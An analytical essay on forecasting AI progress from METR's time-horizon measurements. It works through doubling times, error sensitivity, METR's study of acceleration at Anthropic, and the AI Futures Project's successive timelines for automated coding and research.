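The forecasts differed greatly. The saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. With equal weight on the quadratic and the power law, Moss's average date for an 80% horizon of 125 years was around April 2031. He concluded that the data provide little evidence about the curve's shape and that a forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. AI coding assistants chose the priors for his own analysis, and he judged those priors reasonable.

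The data can probably reveal more than the near-tie suggests. If Moss left out single results, as is usual for this score, then each model's many other results had already determined its estimated ability, and the curve over time hardly affected the prediction. A harder test would leave out the newest AI models and compare how well each curve predicts their results.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. He also saw a bend around where the TH1.1 data begin that no smooth curve fit well, and he took this as a reason to leave the older models out.

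Moss did not test an exponential whose rate changed once, although METR's choice of starting dates suggests such a change. He thought two lines meeting around the release of OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, looked like a better fit to METR's original chart, but he skipped that version because the computation took so long.

*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post about tenfold annual growth, proposes a temporary speed-up instead. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the 3.6-month doubling time reported for Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 suite is right, there is no sign of a slowdown yet, but the figure is also too long to suggest that growth has sped up again since 2024. Newsroom America describes some capabilities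 as still improving exponentially.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a more recent speed-up comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement was a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

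The period before October 2025 includes most of the time when METR's horizons were doubling fastest. If horizons sped up in 2024 and Anthropic sped up again in late 2025, growth looks more like the superexponential curves than a single change of pace. If horizons followed the index exactly, a doubling time of 131 days would shorten to 69. The doubling time reported for the November suite is much longer than that, at 3.6 months (about 110 days), but the study included models that the public has not seen.

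According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October 2026. Including newer models raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could instead reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. If older models are plotted by release date and the unreleased ones by the date when training ended, the recent line will be too steep.

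METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, a figure METR considered very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

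METR listed reasons why the 1.9 estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the choices of method METR examined changed the estimate by more than the interval suggests.

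Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, took out a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the causes would show others how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. These are reasons to put less weight on the 80% figure, which depends heavily on the removed evidence, than on the increase in benchmark scores.

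The index also has a problem that horizons share. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, and that without one nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. An index that gains 15 points in one year and 30 in the next shows that AI improved twice as fast only if the later points represent as much improvement as the earlier ones. This doesn't affect measurements of how fast horizons grow in hours, because an hour is the same length at any point on the chart, but it does affect any inference from a change in that growth rate to a change in how fast AI ability is improving.

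### Evidence from other measures

The research organisation Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in several measures of AI progress and found acceleration in three, mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that cannot be checked this way. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before companies released reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering), so a real change could easily have gone undetected. METR's tasks are mostly programming with automatic scoring, so a speed-up should show most on tasks like these.

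Companies' records of their own work depend less on such tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates agents' success rates on its staff's research tasks in 2026. The last two rows of the table come from drawing a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of their range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
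| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months because the curve became flatter. Naam is right, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But the 50% horizon grew at close to the rate METR found on TH1.0 for models since 2023.

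These implied horizons are rough. The 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents different kinds of work in October than in March. If the curve had the same slope in both months, 0.87 per natural-log unit, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.3 to 4 months instead of every five. Even the faster figures can't show an acceleration, because the series starts in March 2026 and has no earlier pace for comparison.

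## Turning a doubling time into a date

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon, counts the doublings between it and the present horizon, and allows one doubling time for each:

projected date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. A target of one working month, 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, which is log₂ 13.9 = 3.8 doublings away. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, 3.8 doublings take 498 days, which gives a date in June 2027.

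In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The table gives the projected date for both ends of that interval, for the 12-hour estimate, and for that estimate reduced to eight hours to allow for error in the human times. The other two doubling times in the table are METR's estimates of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for models since 2019.

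| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 8 hours | 4.4 | March 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

The bottom row is already ruled out because all three of its dates have passed and, according to Faisal, the strongest models in METR's November 2026 update have horizons of about one working week.

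### How an error in each number moves the date

An error in the estimate of the present horizon moves the projected date by the same amount however far away the target is. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the target is one more doubling away, so the date is one doubling time later.

An error in the doubling time causes a larger error in the date when the target is further away, because it applies to every doubling on the way. If the estimated doubling time is 131 days but the true one is 141, a target 3.8 doublings away arrives 38 days later than forecast, and a target ten doublings away arrives 100 days later.

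Kwa and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the level of the horizons. Their example was OpenAI's o1, whose 39-minute horizon was about eight doublings short of a month. At a doubling time of 218 days, a month-long horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would delay that date by another 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years.

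That comparison uses a factor-of-two error for both numbers, but the doubling time is known more precisely. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, different treatments of the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Starting from Opus 4.6 with a doubling time of 131 days, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by 50 days, and a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves it by 158 days. The two errors would move the date equally only for a target 12 doublings away.

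METR's intervals lead to the same conclusion. The interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 days per doubling, or 52 days over 3.8 doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, or 122 days. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is 132 days. The 95% interval for the date runs from October 2026 to March 2028. About 85% of the variance comes from the starting horizon.

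The errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are not independent if the trend line includes the model that the projection starts from. Overestimating that model's horizon then shortens both the doubling time and the distance to the target, which makes the projected date earlier. A line through METR's four record-setting models of 2025 and Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 70 days if Opus 4.6 is at 66 hours and 154 days if it is at five hours. The projected dates are May 2026 and March 2028, a gap of 22 months. If the doubling time is held at 131 days, the gap is 16 months.

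The date also depends on the task suite. METR (2026) described the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contains. On TH1.0, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, which would move the June 2027 date to October.

### Choosing the target

An error in the target works like an error in the present horizon, with the sign reversed. Twice the target adds one doubling time.

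Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a working month, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. An AI that can handle a month-long task might likewise be able to pick up the background to a project. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. The three doubling times give dates of November 2027, September 2028 and January 2030 for this target. These dates span 26 months, compared with 13 months for the 167-hour target, because the 2,000-hour target is nearly twice as many doublings away.

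The date also depends on the target success rate. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of 167 hours. If 80% horizons also double every 131 days, an agent would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in August 2028, 14 months later than at 50%.

The 167 hours are also a newcomer's working time. In METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio also held on long tasks, a month of a maintainer's work would take a newcomer 835 to 3,000 hours, and the date would move to between April and December 2028. The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, so the true delay should be smaller.

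Cotra doubts that one person's hours are still a good measure of difficulty at these lengths. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, but they can divide up a month-long project, and she suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size by splitting it up. The target would then be 80 hours, and the projected date would move from June 2027 to January 2027. Cotra expects this to work only in part, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who know nothing about the whole project might itself be a two-month task.

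In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the suite's tasks are all self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. He asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. He thought the question had no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person.

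### METR's sensitivity analysis

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested how much their projected date for a 167-hour horizon depended on their data and methods. They randomly varied one element at a time and recomputed the date 10,000 times for each.

| Ingredient | What changed each time | Error that it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which tasks the suite contained | METR has a limited number of tasks |
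| Runs | Which of an agent's runs counted | The same agent can pass once and fail the next time |
| Models | Which AI models the trend line included | The line rests on few models |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of settings for the curve fit, with and without lower weights for large task families | Other reasonable methods |
| Human-time noise | Each task's human time, multiplied by a random factor as large as the differences between baseliners | Timings vary from person to person |

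They put the central estimate in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The introduction gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2031, but the discussion gives it as mid-2028 to mid-2030. The second is probably right, because it is two years wide and centred on mid-2029.

The chart also has a row for the 2024 and 2025 trend alone, in which METR had little confidence. In that row, half of the probability falls in late 2026 and 2027.

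The human-time row is the least reassuring of the five. It uses independent errors, which Kwa reported had minimal effect. He also argued that errors growing with task length would hardly change the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR could be wrong about how much growth sped up in 2025 if it has consistently misjudged the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed. A projection that starts from the newest models depends on that period.

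None of the rows covers the sources of most of METR's uncertainty, which are future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues discussed several ways in which the trend could change:

- Training models to act over many steps may have produced the faster growth since 2024. If companies have used up the easy gains, growth will slow again, though Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that this training would speed the trend up.
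- The computing power used to train the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. It may not be possible to repeat that within five years, which would slow growth somewhat.
- AI could take over part of AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected this to be substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, and to shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

METR later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for obstacles. It reported no evidence of a major limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

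The two-year interval is therefore an estimate of how precisely METR could fit its 2025 trend line. Of the nine dates in the first three rows of the earlier table, only June and October 2028 are as late as the start of that interval. The rest are earlier, mostly because horizons grew faster than the line projected, not because METR fitted it badly.

### An interval for the line and an interval for the next model

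The band around the trend line on METR's original chart shows where the line might have run if METR had used other tasks and runs, not where the next model will fall. Each model lands some distance above or below the line, so a prediction interval for a new model has to be wider than a confidence interval for the line.

For a least-squares line through n models, with a typical gap s between the models and the line, the two intervals extend this far either side, in doublings:

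interval for the line = k × s × √(1/n + D²/S)

interval for a new model = k × s × √(1 + 1/n + D²/S)

D is the distance in days between the date in question and the models' average date, S is the sum of the models' squared distances from that average, and k depends on the number of models. The formulas differ only by the 1 under the square root, which accounts for the new model's own distance from the line.

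The line through METR's four record-setting models of 2025 has a doubling time of 120 days, with s = 0.34 doublings, S = 44,490 and k = 4.3. Opus 4.6 came out 224 days after those models' average release date, when the line gives a time horizon of nine hours. The 95% interval is 2.8 to 29 hours for the line and 1.9 to 42 hours for a new model. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is well inside both, so it would have been weak evidence that growth had changed.

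With more models, the interval for the trend line shrinks, but the interval for a new model's horizon shrinks much less. Suppose 12 models came out at equal intervals over six years and typically fall half a doubling from the line. One year after the last of them, the line is uncertain by a factor of 1.7 either way, and a new model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2.5. Even if unlimited data fixed the line exactly, a new model could still fall within a factor of two above or below it. At a doubling time of 207 days, a factor of two is nearly seven months of growth in either direction.

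When companies release many models a year, the first to pass any threshold tends to be one above the trend line. The first model with a 167-hour time horizon is therefore likely to arrive before the line reaches 167 hours. With a 131-day doubling time, a model half a doubling above the line reaches the target about two months before the line does.

### Projecting past the longest task

The longest task in TH1.0 and TH1.1 takes a person 30 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, and only the first 1.3 of them stay within 30 hours, so about two-thirds of the projection covers task lengths at which METR had never tested an agent.

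An error in that region would not show up in the existing data. Difficulty could flatten beyond 30 hours, as Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or it could rise more steeply. If it rose half as fast there as it does elsewhere, steady improvement in AI would move the date from June 2027 to January 2027. If it rose twice as fast, the date would be May 2028.

The shape of the trend matters more the further the projection goes. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 131 days, the 3.8 doublings to a one-month horizon would take 432 days instead of 498. Ten doublings would take 853 days instead of 1,310. METR explains on its page of current estimates that, because horizons show no sign of slowing, it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. Such a curve looks like an exponential at first, and with data from only that part, small differences lead to very different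 ceilings, so the data can't rule out a ceiling.

It will also be hard to tell when a model has reached a 167-hour horizon. At a slope of 0.87 per natural-log unit, such an agent would still succeed on a quarter of 590-hour tasks, and four timed attempts at one of those tasks would take nearly as long as all the human timing for TH1.0. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 has longer tasks and raises this limit, but a working year would still be far longer than any task METR can feasibly time.

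### How earlier projections turned out

METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 207 days has been too slow so far. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on TH1.0 in April 2025, and extending the trend from there gives about five hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is just above the projection. Starting instead from o3's TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes raises the projection to 5.4 hours, just inside the interval.

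The fitted line was further from 167 hours than o3 was, because o3 was above the line. Starting from o3's horizon, the trend with a 207-day doubling time reaches 167 hours in December 2028, about half a year before the paper's central estimate.

In his January 2026 note, Kwa estimated that time horizons had grown roughly sixfold in the nine months since the paper's publication, while a 207-day doubling time would have given 2.5-fold growth. He still stood by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months and by a date of 2030 for the one-month horizon. The row of the 2025 chart that METR trusted least, with half its probability in late 2026 and 2027, now looks more accurate.

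Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful projection can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at roughly five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

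Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and by 5 March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

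Her January range was narrow for a forecast of a measured horizon. Its 80th percentile was 2.7 times its 20th, while the interval for Opus 4.6 implies a ratio of about three between the same percentiles from measurement error alone, before adding any uncertainty about future progress.

Faisal reports a time horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. That already matches Cotra's 80th percentile, with almost four months of the year left. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, they would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, much closer to Cotra's March guess than to her January one.

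Forecasts of accelerating growth have missed in the other direction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter compared this with the faster-than-exponential line in AI 2027, a widely read scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and estimated from its graph that the line reached four hours at the end of 2025. In Zhao's fits, the best 80% horizons of late 2025 were about 55 minutes. METR's method probably makes 80% horizons too short, but even twice 55 minutes would be less than half of four hours. The comparison is rough because the four-hour figure is one reader's estimate from a graph.

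The growth from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle which doubling time is right, because the doubling time it implies depends on the starting horizon for Opus 4.6. Growth from 12 hours to 40 in seven months is a doubling every 121 days, while starting from eight hours gives a doubling every 90 days. The two models' horizons also come from different task suites, so part of the growth may be an effect of the new tasks.

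Projecting from the November figures avoids mixing suites. Starting at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in April 2027. If the 40-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date could be as early as December 2026 or as late as August 2027. Faisal gives no intervals for the figures, so this range covers only part of the error.

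## From a long horizon to automated research

Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when an agent's horizon will reach a chosen length. To predict when research will be automated, they also have to judge what length is enough for an AI to replace researchers. No experiment can settle that, because no AI has yet replaced a research staff.

People have picked very different thresholds. Kwa and colleagues used one working month. Cotra considered whether 80 hours might be enough if agents can split up larger projects. Until April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, required an 80% horizon of three years. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because nobody has defined precisely which tasks the suite is meant to represent.

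Even a month-long time horizon may be too short to imply a large speed-up in AI progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most still thought the speed-up unlikely. These answers predate METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

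### How much the threshold moves the date

At 131 days per doubling, raising the threshold from one working month to one working year (2,000 hours) delays the date by about 15 months. Requiring three working years adds another seven months. These gaps depend only on the doubling time and the ratio between the thresholds, so even a perfect METR measurement of Opus 4.6 would not change them.

They do depend on the growth curve. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes 131 days. Depending on the curve, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

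| Horizon that counts as enough | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 131 days | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| One working year | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| Three working years | April 2028 | April 2029 | December 2030 |
| No finite horizon | September 2029 | never | never |

The choice of curve changes the projected date by four months for a one-month threshold and by 32 months for a three-year threshold. Someone with a high threshold therefore needs to know much more about the curve, but the data provide the least evidence about it at those lengths.

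The last row is a serious possibility. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AI that automates all of a company's coding. It argues that growth will accelerate because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Kwa called this a good argument. However, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration will start or how strong it will be, and a forecast for the next few years needs both.

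### The 2025 forecast and its critics

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025 with a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder. That forecast also relied on METR's trend, and with median settings it gave 2027 or 2028.

Two months later, the pseudonymous titotal (2025) criticized it at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerns the accelerating growth curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the probability of that curve to about zero when trying out the forecast's code.

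Such a curve deserves suspicion because the forecast date depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape and only weakly on the measured horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever its starting value. Suppose METR had overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon a thousandfold, and the true figure were 43 seconds instead of 12 hours. A one-year horizon would then arrive 43 months later than forecast with steady 131-day doublings, but only 13 months later with the accelerating curve.

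Someone who had read titotal's draft picked out another weakness, the lack of error bars on the parameters that mattered most to the result.

The forecasters accepted that their work was imperfect but called it the "least bad" forecast of its kind. They also argued that publishing it let others criticise their reasoning and build on it. One of them, Eli Lifland, had released a revised version on 8 June, which titotal said answered some of the objections but not most of them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributed much of the dispute to different views on how closely a curve has to match past data, and said titotal was too strict in several places.

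We can start from this forecast because it is the least bad one available, but that doesn't tell us how wide the interval should be. Lifland seems to have agreed in practice. The calculation gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the calculation to contain mistakes he had not found.

### The AI Futures Model

The group rebuilt its method in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and later a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. For the Automated Coder it works roughly like this:

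1. Extrapolate METR's horizons.
2. Guess the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would have.
3. Convert that horizon into effective compute, so that the date depends on how fast companies can add computing power and improve their algorithms.
4. Allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for doublings that get easier at longer horizons.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a distribution of dates.

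Going from automated coding to automated research also requires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. METR's time horizons don't measure this skill directly.

The rebuilt simulation put full automation of coding three to five years later than the 2025 version did. The AI Futures Project attributed the later date mainly to better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. It said the change in method had moved its views more than the new evidence had.

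With Lifland's settings, the simulation's median was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, so the middle 80% of his distribution covered about 57 years, a spread that the median alone doesn't show.

Kwa traced much of the spread to one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. In his note for METR, he wrote that this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it.

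### The April 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. The group had switched to TH1.1 and added newer AI models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

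The shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower threshold. From Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, three working years is 12.3 doublings away, or 68 months at the old doubling time. Cutting the threshold to one year removes nine months, and cutting the doubling time to four months removes another 16. That leaves 43 months, which would end in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so the rest of the difference must come from other parts of the simulation, such as the accelerating curve and AI's help with research.

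The lower threshold also shows that a forecaster's threshold and estimate of the present horizon aren't independent. A strong new AI model raised the measured horizon and, in the same update, led the forecaster to lower the threshold. Both changes bring the forecast date forward, so if Opus 4.6's results overstated its ability, the error affected the forecast twice.

### Replacing the horizon with coding uplift

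By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew the right threshold and people disagreed about the curve. It added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

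This makes the threshold matter less. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, as the group's full simulation does, delays the date by only about four months. But the starting uplift is much harder to measure than a horizon. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4. With the other settings unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and one of 4 gives September 2027.

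All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak support for the dates because the same few people guessed the settings for every method, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his uplift settings.

Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, thought the simulation was too confident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

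### The November 2026 update

The group's forecasts moved again less than three months later. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

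The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
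| Simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much AI speeds up software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

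The dates span about 16 months, and most of the methods don't use METR's horizons directly. The methods aren't independent, because several depend on the same METR report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work. The earliest date comes from runs that the group had considered very unlikely in August, so its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is in its least tested region. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

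The 1.7 is uncertain because it comes from attributing about 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration to AI. If the acceleration were 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the same calculation would give 1.24, a much smaller shock to the August forecast. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR disagrees, at least about computing power.

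In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

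### Benchmark tasks and real research

All the forecasts that start from horizons assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to research. Kwa's note for METR lists reasons why it may not carry over fully. The tasks need little background knowledge, have clear goals and are less messy than real work. METR also tends to build tasks that AI models can't do yet but might do within a year or two, which could bias the selection. And companies can train AI models on anything a computer can score, so a scorable benchmark tends to overstate how well the models do elsewhere.

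Kwa and colleagues (2025) rated how messy the tasks in METR's suite were. Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks but did not obviously improve more slowly on them. If that holds for research, messiness delays when agents reach a given horizon without changing the doubling time. For example, if their horizon is four times shorter on real tasks, they need two more doublings to reach the same horizon there. But the messier tasks in METR's suite still had automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

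Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to whether AI models can do it. Kwa reported that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026) among the critics of using time horizons outside software. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly track the hours involved.

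The most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. Naam estimated that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. He found that the 80% horizons predicted from a general capability index, which has tracked METR's horizons in the past, were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The horizons predicted by the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long.

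At 131 days per doubling, a 33-fold gap means a delay of 22 months. Naam argues that the delay will grow, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has lagged behind the benchmark trend.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a much smaller gap in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and does not think the gap is growing rapidly. On software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, it puts the 50% horizon at around 20 times longer than on METR's suite.

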